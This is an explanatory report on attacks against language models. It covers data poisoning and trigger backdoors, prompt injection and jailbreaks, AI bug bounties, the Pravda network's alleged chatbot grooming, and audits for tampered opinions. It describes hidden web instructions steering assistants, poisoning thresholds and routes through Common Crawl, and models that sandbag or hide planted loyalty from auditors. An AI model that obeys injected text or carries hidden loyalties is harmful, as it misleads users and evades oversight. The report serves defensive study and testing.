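# Testing language models for poisoning and adversarial prompts, and the case for paid AI bug bounties

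## What are poisoning, adversarial prompts, red teaming and bug bounties?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is roughly a word or part of one. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. The models learn from enormous quantities of text, and people then direct them with more text, such as questions, documents and web pages. Attackers can exploit both kinds of text. Data poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. An adversarial prompt is input written to make a finished model do something its developer tried to prevent.

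Developers look for such weaknesses through red teaming, authorised testing in which people or programs act as attackers. Some also run bug bounties, which are standing or time-limited offers to pay outsiders for flaw reports that meet published terms. Both practices come from conventional computer security, and parts of them fit language models badly.

### Where text enters a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build a model. They first collect and clean a huge body of text, much of it from the public internet. In pretraining, the model makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples while the training software adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce errors. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model, which writes fluently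 but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

Two shorter rounds of training follow. In fine-tuning on examples, the developer trains the base model on a small, carefully chosen set of good answers. In training on human preferences, people compare pairs of answers, and a second program learns to predict which they would prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that this program scores highly.

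Once the model is in use, ordinary conversations do not change its weights. The model responds to the text that the surrounding software gives it, which usually includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and any documents or web pages the software has fetched. Developers also train the model again after release, often by further fine-tuning, so the earlier stages recur during a product's life.

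Poisoning can happen at any stage of training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the vocabulary of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, lists pretraining data, fine-tuning examples and human feedback as possible points of entry. Pretraining is exposed because developers gather text from so many places, and the later stages because developers may recruit large numbers of contributors. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that almost anyone can put text on the public internet, and in that government institute's experiments as few as 250 documents were enough to poison every model tested. A company that builds on somebody else's model also runs the risk that the supplier has tampered with it.

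Jailbreaks and prompt injections happen later, when the model is in use. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt or technique that gets a model past its safeguards. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or email, that turns the system against its user. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks partly by what the attacker must control. A poisoner must control some of the training data, a jailbreaker only needs to be able to send the model prompts, and someone planting a prompt injection must control a page or file that the system will later open.

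### One coffee brand, four attacks

Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant to review Brindlemoor, an imaginary brand of coffee.

In the simplest case, somebody has slipped flattering material about Brindlemoor into the training data, and the model now praises the coffee to everyone who asks. This is sentiment poisoning, which is data poisoning meant to make a model speak well or badly of a chosen person, product or idea. Some papers call it sentiment steering.

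A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The backdoored model describes Brindlemoor fairly to nearly everyone, including its bitter aftertaste, and praises it lavishly only when the request contains an odd phrase the attacker chose. A tester could ask it many plain questions about coffee and find nothing wrong. In practice the two cases overlap, because the brand's own name can serve as the trigger.

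A hidden instruction in a web page can change an assistant's answer without changing the model. For example, the shopper might ask the assistant to compare the coffees on a shopping site where the owner has added an instruction, invisible to human readers, for AI systems to recommend Brindlemoor. Another shopper, whose assistant reads a different site, would get an honest answer. An investigator who inspected only the model would find no fault in it, because the cause is in the page. If the assistant is an agent, a system with tools for taking actions as well as answering questions, the hidden text might also lead it to place an order.

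In all three cases the shopper is the victim, but in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker. Say the developer has trained the assistant to refuse to write fake customer testimonials, and a Brindlemoor salesman finds a phrasing that gets it to write them anyway. If his trick works only for that one request, it is a narrow jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* was set up to find this kind. The categories can also combine. Vassilev and colleagues note that a poisoner could plant a backdoor whose trigger acts as a universal jailbreak for anyone who knows it.

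### The main safeguards

Developers rely on four main kinds of protection in front of the public:

- Refusal training: developers train the model to decline dangerous requests, and include known jailbreaks among the training examples.
- Safety classifiers: separate AI systems check requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous.
- Monitoring: the company searches records of use for signs of abuse, and can then ban an account or repair a weakness.
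- Access limits: the company restricts who may use a model, how many requests they may send, or which capabilities they may reach.

Anthropic used all four for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. They are layered so that an attacker has to defeat several at once. Each layer has a drawback, though, and classifiers inconvenience ordinary users. They block what Anthropic calls a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but look too much like dangerous ones. Anthropic widened this margin for Fable 5, accepting more wrongly blocked requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

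These four protections mainly guard against jailbreaks. Developers can counter poisoning by filtering training data and checking that a downloaded dataset matches what its publisher released, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that poisoned items in a very large collection may be very difficult to find. The more dependable measures against prompt injection limit the damage. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C recommends that a model processing text from an outside party have no more privileges than that party would. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to do anything the stranger could not.

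### Who does the testing, and who pays

People often call any attempt to break a model "red teaming," but outsiders and insiders do this work under quite different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Who authorises it | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | The developer's staff or invited specialists | The developer, by agreement | Usually all the testers, by salary or contract, whatever they find |
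| Prize contest | Entrants, for as long as the contest runs | The organiser, for the systems the rules name | The entrants who win prizes |
| Bug bounty | Outsiders, sometimes only those the company accepts | The company, within a published scope | Those whose reports meet the terms |
| Plain reporting channel | Anyone with a flaw to report | Possibly nobody: a company can accept a report without having permitted the testing behind it | Nobody |

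The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does red teaming in the strict sense. Its specialists look for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems under voluntary arrangements described in its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Professional Security reported that the institute also helped to judge a contest, the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge. Open invitations can bring in many attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one crowd-sourced effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

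Anthropic runs both a bounty and an unpaid reporting channel on HackerOne, an outside platform. For jailbreaks that could help someone make biological weapons, researchers apply, wait for acceptance, sign a non-disclosure agreement and earn money for qualifying findings. For jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks using Fable 5, anyone may submit a report without signing such an agreement, but nobody is paid, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Feedback buttons inside a product are weaker than either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's, got no acknowledgement and found no place to explain the method behind a bad answer. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and 18% explicitly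 mentioned risks particular to AI.

Usage of "red team" is loosest about whether testers have permission. In computer security, a red team has permission by definition. In AI, the term has come to cover outsiders who test released systems with or without explicit consent, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Testers without consent may be breaking the company's terms of service, so Longpre and colleagues call for a safe harbour, which is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits, prosecution or account bans. A tester who finds a flaw must then decide whom to tell. The software convention is coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately first and publishing it after an embargo, a limited period in which the company can fix it.

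### Why a model flaw is unlike a software bug

Bug bounties were developed for ordinary programs, where a bug is usually a mistake in instructions that somebody wrote. An engineer can reproduce it, find the faulty lines and correct them. A language model's behaviour comes from weights set by training, so there is no line such as "praise Brindlemoor" for an engineer to find and correct.

The first difficulty is reproducing the fault. Most systems pick each token partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose the poisoned model gushes about Brindlemoor in one answer out of twenty. A tester who asks ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of never seeing it. Even if the tester does see it, an engineer who tries to confirm the report may not. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts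 that produce the forbidden behaviour under a stated grading rule. A low rate does not prove safety. Vassilev and colleagues caution that evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, money or luck could achieve.

Repair is also harder. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the visitor's text to the database in a way that ensures it never runs as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection, because they process both instructions and data as tokens to continue from. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and he warns about filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack without limit. Jailbreaks present a similar problem. Developers train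 models against the examples they have while attackers look for new ones, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a game of cat and mouse. If the weights can be downloaded, the developer also cannot be sure that users will install the improved version.

People disagree about how far this should discourage anyone. Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks, partly because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing to methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, partly supports both views. It argues that every model's line between acceptable and forbidden requests will always have gaps, because it is an approximation learned from examples. But it also cites defences that Anthropic tested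 for more than 1,700 hours, up to January 2026, in which testers found some narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. This suggests that a developer can make attacks much rarer and harder, even though it can't certify that none remain.

People also disagree about whether a given behaviour is a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It uses "incident" only for an event that has already led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. Whether something is a flaw therefore depends on whose policy applies, and policies differ. The paper compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems. Some accepted only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and Google's programme accepted three of the four types of prompt attack that Google had defined.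 Anthropic does not consider a user getting Claude to reveal its system prompt a cybersecurity risk, because the company publishes those prompts. A glowing review of Brindlemoor is a milder example of the same uncertainty, since it might be the work of a poisoner or might reflect what coffee drinkers wrote.

People who agree that a flaw exists may still disagree about how bad it is. A severity score is meant to settle this by rating how much harm the flaw could do, so that a company can decide how fast and how strongly to respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that in 2025 the NCSC and AISI still listed how to judge severity among their open questions, particularly when nobody knows how a customer will deploy the model. According to CNAS, Anthropic and the US government disagreed in June 2026, within days of Fable 5's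 release, about how serious a reported weakness was. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the government took it seriously enough to bar all foreign nationals from using the model.

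## How much poisoned data does it take to change what a model says?

The amount depends heavily on what the attacker wants. In UK AISI's experiments, 250 documents were enough, but the attack only taught models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Researchers who tried to shift a model's opinions mostly used more, from 0.1% to 5% of the data in the training stage they attacked. One group found that later training removed most of the effect.

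In nearly all of these experiments, researchers train one copy of a model on clean data and another on data with some poisoned items mixed in, then compare the two. The largest model poisoned from the start of pretraining in these experiments had 13 billion parameters (weights). The largest open model poisoned during fine-tuning, which costs far less, had 72 billion.

### Pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive the two later rounds of training that turn a base model into an assistant. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, then put them through both later rounds. Poisoned data made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, or 100 million.

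They planted four behaviours, each in its own set of models. Three depended on a trigger, which made the model produce gibberish, repeat the private text in the prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth was a belief that needed no trigger, either that one product is better than its rival or that a false statement is true, such as "California is larger than Texas".

The attack that made models produce gibberish worked best. After all the later training, the poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger, and they answered like clean models without it. The attack that made models repeat the prompt also worked, except at the smallest model size, where a handwritten attack on a clean model did better. The jailbreak attack failed, but not because of safety training, since the models could not produce coherent harmful answers in response to the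 trigger even before that training.

Zhang and colleagues tested the planted beliefs by comparing the probability a model gave to a sentence favouring the planted answer with the probability it gave to the opposite sentence. On questions kept out of training, poisoned models leaned towards the planted answer for both products and facts. This is evidence that pretraining can instil a lasting opinion, but a change in which of two sentences is more probable is a weaker result than an assistant volunteering the opinion in conversation. They also reported that poisoning 0.001% of the data was enough, but only to make models produce gibberish. They did not test the beliefs at any share below 0.1%.

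Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) then asked whether the poisoned share of the training data is the right thing to measure. Their study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the bigger models got more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They trained 72 models in total, counting repeats and variations in the amount of clean text.

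The researchers tried to make the models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger. They measured the effect by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the attack worked about as well on both.

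The same group tested whether the pattern held for a different behaviour, switching from English to German in response to a trigger. To save money, they continued pretraining a partly trained public model of 6.9 billion parameters, using data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. Again, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples in the training data. Further training on clean data alone slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether either backdoor would survive realistic safety training.

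### Why a count and a percentage imply different risks

UK AISI notes that earlier researchers had assumed an attacker must control some percentage of the training data. If so, a bigger training set would be safer. At 0.1%, an attacker would need 1,000 documents in a corpus of 1 million, but 1 million documents in a corpus of 1 billion, which few people could plant unnoticed.

If an attack takes a fixed count of 250 poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant the same number in either corpus. Their share drops from 0.025% of the smaller corpus to 0.000025% of the larger one, or one document in 4 million. The larger corpus also draws on more websites, so the attacker has more places to put them. They are also harder for the developer to find. Someone who reads 10,000 documents chosen at random has about a 92% chance of finding at least one of the 250 in the smaller corpus, but only about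 a 0.25% chance in the larger one.

Changing what a model says about a politician or a brand of coffee may take more than 250 web pages. A trigger phrase invented by the attacker appears nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicts the poisoned pages, whereas a real brand has reviews, complaints and news stories that do. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data.

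### Opinions planted in pretraining

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues come closer to the question about opinions in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They planted a preference for one company over its competitor in small models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using three pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. Poison made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. On 20 held-out items per pair, they measured how often a model gave higher probability to the sentence favouring the promoted company. Unpoisoned models did so a little over 50% of the time.

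The table gives some of their results. The token counts are calculated from the model sizes and poisoned shares they report, at about 40 training tokens per parameter.

| Model size | Share poisoned | Poisoned tokens (approx.) | Shift in base model | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 points | +1.5 points |
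| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points | +2.7 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 points | +2.3 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

In the base models too, the amount of poisoned data seems to matter more than its share of the training data. The 65-million-parameter and 709-million-parameter models moved by similar amounts after training on similar quantities of poison, although the larger one had trained on eleven times as much clean text. The match is only approximate, since a 150-million-parameter model moved 16 points on about 600,000 poisoned tokens, while the largest model moved 11 points on 520,000. Graf and colleagues did not design the experiment to settle this, but a rule based on percentages alone would not easily explain their results.

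As the last column shows, ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples removed most of the preference, and it removed more in the larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, two or three points remained, which may be noise with so few test items. In one of the three text formats the group tried, nothing remained at that size. Zhang and colleagues found that planted beliefs persisted in models up to 7 billion parameters, so the two studies disagree about how much survives fine-tuning. They used different fine-tuning data and amounts of poison, and nobody has yet run the comparison that would explain the disagreement.

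*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments at four model sizes with two kinds of poison, gibberish and answers in the wrong language. Sensitivity to the poison changed over the course of training as well as with model size, which suggests that a threshold measured at one point in training may not hold at another. This doesn't contradict the 250-document result, because the paper measures how much the poison damages a model's predictions on clean text rather than whether a backdoor fires.

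These researchers all put the poison straight into the training set, but a real attacker would first have to get it through the developer's collection and filtering. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds of this for comments left on public web pages, using Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers train on. They detected comments on 3.4% of pages. About 72% of comments survived the conversion of a page to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the quality filters. Together, these rates give an attacker about a 0.13% chance of success per page, so getting 250 poisoned documents into the final set would mean trying roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could manage this, but they ran the whole test as a simulation and acknowledge that websites' defences against bots could make the attacker's real odds worse. They also studied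 only one openly published filtering system, and the large companies may filter differently.

Some developers have a model rewrite web text before they train on it, and the kind of poison also affects how much survives this step. When Graf and colleagues simulated it, the rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the planted opinions. Planted opinions, such as a sentence praising an airliner, are therefore easier to get past a filter, although gibberish is easier to teach.

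### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sets are small, so a given number of poisoned examples makes up a much larger share of them. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) is an early demonstration. The researchers fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten tasks with roughly 500 examples each, and added between 20 and 400 poisoned examples to make the models treat any text containing the phrase "James Bond" as positive. They then tested the models on negative texts containing the phrase, from thirteen tasks not used in training. With enough poisoned examples, the models labelled nearly all of these texts positive. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, a 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these errors as the 770-million-parameter model.

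This was an important early sign that a slant could spread from a few tasks to others. But Wan and colleagues measured how a model classifies other people's sentences. A model that labels an insult to James Bond as a compliment won't necessarily praise him when asked about him.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and four of OpenAI's GPT models. One of their datasets had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden and the rest were harmless passages from books. They then asked the models 50 new questions about him and scored the bias of the answers from 0 to 1.

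GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the maximum score after five passes through the data. OpenAI's moderation system blocked the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, so the researchers could not score it. Among the open models, larger ones picked up more bias. The score rose by 0.04 each time the size grew by a factor of about 2.7, or by about 0.15 from the smallest model to the largest. This trend was modest, and it was statistically significant only after the fourth and fifth passes. Google's Gemma-2 family was probably an exception, with larger versions harder to poison.

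Bowen and colleagues used this dataset to imitate a company that fine-tunes a model on news articles and carelessly collects too many from one side. A slant alone therefore does not prove tampering. They also caution that the lowest share of poisoned data they tested, 0.5%, may be orders of magnitude above what an attacker could achieve by posting on the web.

Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, as in pretraining, an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage of the data. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zhang and colleagues had failed to plant this sort of jailbreak in pretraining, but the Llama model had less to learn because it could already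 hold a conversation and follow instructions.

### Preference data

For the last stage, training on human preferences, many developers use public collections of people's comparisons, which an attacker might be able to alter.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a particular name favorably or unfavorably, without any trigger. They used six names (Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell), two sentiments and two datasets, for a total of 24 cases. They tested one model, with 11 billion parameters, and poisoned between 1% and 5% of the data. They counted a case as a success if the wanted mentions kept increasing over three rounds of training and appeared in at least 10% of answers by the end.

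Eighteen of the 24 cases succeeded. Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In ten of the twelve positive cases, at least 95% of answers mentioned the name favourably, while in five of the negative cases unfavourable mentions never rose above 3%. But the strongest results would make poor propaganda, because users would soon notice a model that works Coca Cola into nearly every answer, whatever the question. The attack also relied on poisoning both the model's own training examples and the program that scores its answers. When the researchers substituted a clean scoring program, it seldom picked the poisoned answers unless they were already in the majority.

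The choice of model can matter more than the quantity of poison. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) poisoned 3% of the preference data for each of 22 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, so that a trigger would make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They then measured how much more often it did so than a clean model. Averaged over the four targets, the rise was less than 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B and about 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Results also varied by target within a single model, with Llama-3-8B rising by 6 points for Tesla and 86 for Trump. Size did not predict the outcome. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the effect grew from 8 points in the smallest model to 78 at 14 billion parameters, then dropped to 54 at 32 billion. These results fit poorly with the trend Bowen and colleagues found, although *PoisonBench* counts mentions, not praise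 or blame, and studies a different stage of training.

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01% to 5%, and the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line with that share. For Qwen-1.5-14B and Tesla, if the logarithm in their equation is natural, 1% poison would multiply the mention rate by nearly 5, but 0.1% would multiply it by less than 1.2. The mention rate starts well below 1%, so 0.1% poison would have little effect in this case, although they conclude that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model.

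The training method may matter too. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model directly from the pairs of answers, whereas the older proximal policy optimisation (PPO) relies on a separate scoring program. They poisoned the training data of three models of about 7 billion parameters so that a trigger would produce harmful answers, and had GPT-4 rate the harm from 1 to 5. They report that the attack worked on DPO with 0.5% of the data poisoned, about 212 examples, while earlier work on PPO had needed at least 4%.

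That contrast depends largely on how the attacker picks examples. When the researchers poisoned the most influential 0.5% of the data, which they identified using a model already trained on the clean data, Llama 2's harm rating reached 3.42. When they chose 0.5% at random, the rating reached only 2.26, and they had to poison 4% to reach 3.43. An attacker who couldn't identify the most influential examples would find DPO about as hard to poison as PPO. Attacks without a trigger were much harder still. In those attacks, poisoning a carefully chosen 25% of the data had about the same effect as poisoning 50% at random.

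### Attempts to sway chatbots through the web

The most closely studied case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The sites seem to have very few readers, and The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network appeared to be writing for chatbots instead of people, as Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

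A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. NewsGuard asked them about 15 false stories the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, repeating each one from Manchester and from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 8% of answers, and in most of those the chatbot disputed the claim or called it unverified. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for including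 in its figure answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

They attribute the Pravda links to data voids, topics on which reputable sources have published little or nothing. The links appeared almost entirely in answers to very specific questions that matched Pravda stories on topics mainstream outlets had not covered. They argue that if grooming had worked, the links would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

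The low numbers are a persuasive guide to what ordinary users will see, though 13 questions in English is a small test. The argument about causes is weaker, because a propagandist who understood search engines would target topics nobody else has written about, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids on purpose. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes grooming as something hostile states may do by targeting data voids. Lawfare also distinguishes false stories that reach chatbots because they have already spread widely online from deliberate efforts to corrupt the systems, and researchers can't tell the two apart by counting Pravda links.

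Neither audit is good evidence about training. The chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested could search the web, and a chatbot that links to a page has usually just fetched it. Press coverage blurred the difference between training and retrieval. Meduza headlined its article *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), but in the passage it quotes, NewsGuard accuses the network of infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". Some of NewsGuard's 15 stories dated from as late as February 2025, only weeks before it published, so the chatbots are unlikely to have learned them in pretraining.

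If the trouble comes from search, the company can fix it by blocking the offending sites, but blocking them doesn't remove claims that the model has already learned in training.

For evidence about training, researchers have to look at the data itself. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, searched Common Crawl for the Pravda network's English-language pages. Common Crawl held 37 of them in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. It is therefore very unlikely to have supplied much Pravda text to the models NewsGuard tested in early 2025, but newer models could have learned from a good deal more.

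It is unknown whether they did. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large model without chat training, the openings of articles to see whether it would complete them word for word. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its material. The model reproduced almost exactly a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year. It did not reproduce anything from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 pages from its main site. A developer's filters may therefore remove text that is in Common Crawl, or the model may not memorise it.

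DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data and forecasts that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew" future answers. The evidence for the first claim shows only that some propaganda got in. A model that can recite an RT article has memorised it, but it may still answer accurately when someone asks about the laboratories. As for the forecast, 40,000 pages is far more than 250, but the 250 documents all taught the same behaviour, while the Pravda pages cover many subjects and compete with other reporting on most of them. Even if they all appeared in a single monthly crawl of 2 billion pages, they would make up 0.002% of it. DFRLab also says that only a full retraining can remove the material once it is in the weights. That looks too pessimistic, because clean fine-tuning removed most of the planted brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' larger models.

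The risk is greater in languages with little text online, where one publisher can supply a large part of what a model reads. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembled 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. That is far above any share in the pretraining experiments, and a government can reach it openly by publishing a lot in a language where few others do. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) addresses a related problem by filtering Russian state propaganda out of the model's training data, which its developers believe nobody had done before. They also filter Russian-language text by topic, because Russian law punishes dissent on some subjects and the remaining web pages on them mostly repeat the official view.

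## How do testers check whether a model's opinions have been tampered with?

The most reliable check is to compare the suspect model with an otherwise identical one that hasn't been tampered with, as researchers did in the poisoning experiments. Auditors seldom have such a model, so researchers study the problem in simulations, where one group plants an opinion in a model and another tries to find it. Testers do much better when they know which subject to ask about. Access to the training data or the model's weights can also help, although an attacker who expects a particular check can sometimes defeat it.

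### Setting up a simulated campaign

Researchers first state what an attacker can access and what he wants. In *Insider Training*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues imagined an insider at an AI company who could edit the training data or control the program that scores the model's answers. The insider wanted the model to favour either the United Kingdom or turkeys (the bird). The company would notice a training run whose only purpose was propaganda, so the insider had to hide the attack in a legitimate run, which taught a 12-billion-parameter model to give shorter answers.

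Next the researchers plant the opinion in a research model that the public can't access, and train the twin on the same material without the poison. The original model, which has had none of this training, is a poor substitute for the twin. Draganov and colleagues found that their poisoned models scored 10 to 15 points lower than the original on MMLU Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. From that comparison alone, a tester can't tell whether the poison or the training for brevity lowered the scores.

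Someone outside the test team then hands over the models under coded names, ideally with some harmless decoys included to show how often the testers wrongly flag a model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AISI exercise that used three decoys, though it tested for hidden abilities rather than altered opinions. The testers judged only one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three decoys. When the rules later let them train the models, they still got only two right.

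The testers question each model about the target and about matched subjects, chosen to be as similar to it as possible. For Brindlemoor, the imaginary coffee, these would be other coffees of about the same price and quality. If the suspect model describes all the coffees more favorably than its twin does, its training may have made it more positive in general. Tampering is a better explanation if the difference appears only for Brindlemoor.

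Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, used this control on a model they had trained to be secretly loyal to one politician. They gave it prompts that described the suspected loyalty, then repeated the prompts with the names of four other politicians. The model showed loyalty in 18% of answers about the politician it was trained to be loyal to and 4% to 8% of answers about the others. Without this comparison, a tester might have attributed the whole 18% to the training.

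When the testers report, the organisers count misses (poisoned models the testers cleared) and false alarms (untampered models the testers flagged as poisoned). A tester can easily keep either count at zero on its own, for example by flagging every model to avoid misses.

### The usual measures

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, examined 65 papers and found that researchers used the same words for different things. For example, some called an attack stealthy if it was hard to detect, and others if it needed only a small share of the data. The review therefore sets out formal definitions.

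Its version of the attack success rate allows for partial success. The tester grades each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it shows the planted behaviour, such as flattery of Brindlemoor, and averages the grades. For opinions, the useful figure is the shift in sentiment, which is the suspect model's average minus the twin's. A model may speak well of Brindlemoor 60% of the time simply because the coffee is good, but if its twin does so 50% of the time, there is still a shift of 10 percentage points to explain.

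Measuring a backdoor takes two such figures, one with the trigger and one without. Fu and colleagues calculated both by comparing the poisoned model with a clean twin. In Qwen-1.5-14B, poisoning raised the rate of Starbucks mentions by 97.5 percentage points when the trigger was present, but changed it by no more than 0.4 points when the trigger was absent. Some backdoors also affect responses without the trigger. In Llama-2-13B, the difference without it was 16 points, which a tester could easily have picked up.

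Testers also check whether tampering has changed a model's performance on ordinary tasks, which Fendley and colleagues call clean performance. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared backdoored models with models fine-tuned on clean data. Scores on three standard tests hardly differed. On a fourth, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the difference in accuracy ranged from -7.5 to +10 points. A developer could treat a difference that large as a warning, but couldn't tell from it what the attacker had planted.

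Two further measures, persistence through later training and efficiency (success relative to the amount of poison), concern the attack more than the audit.

### How many answers a tester needs

Suppose the twin speaks favourably of Brindlemoor in 50% of its answers and the suspect model does so in 60%. With 20 answers from each, the difference could easily be luck. By convention, a tester accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists (the 5% level) and wants an 80% chance of catching a real one (80% power). For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed from each model is roughly

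n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here that gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 answers per model.

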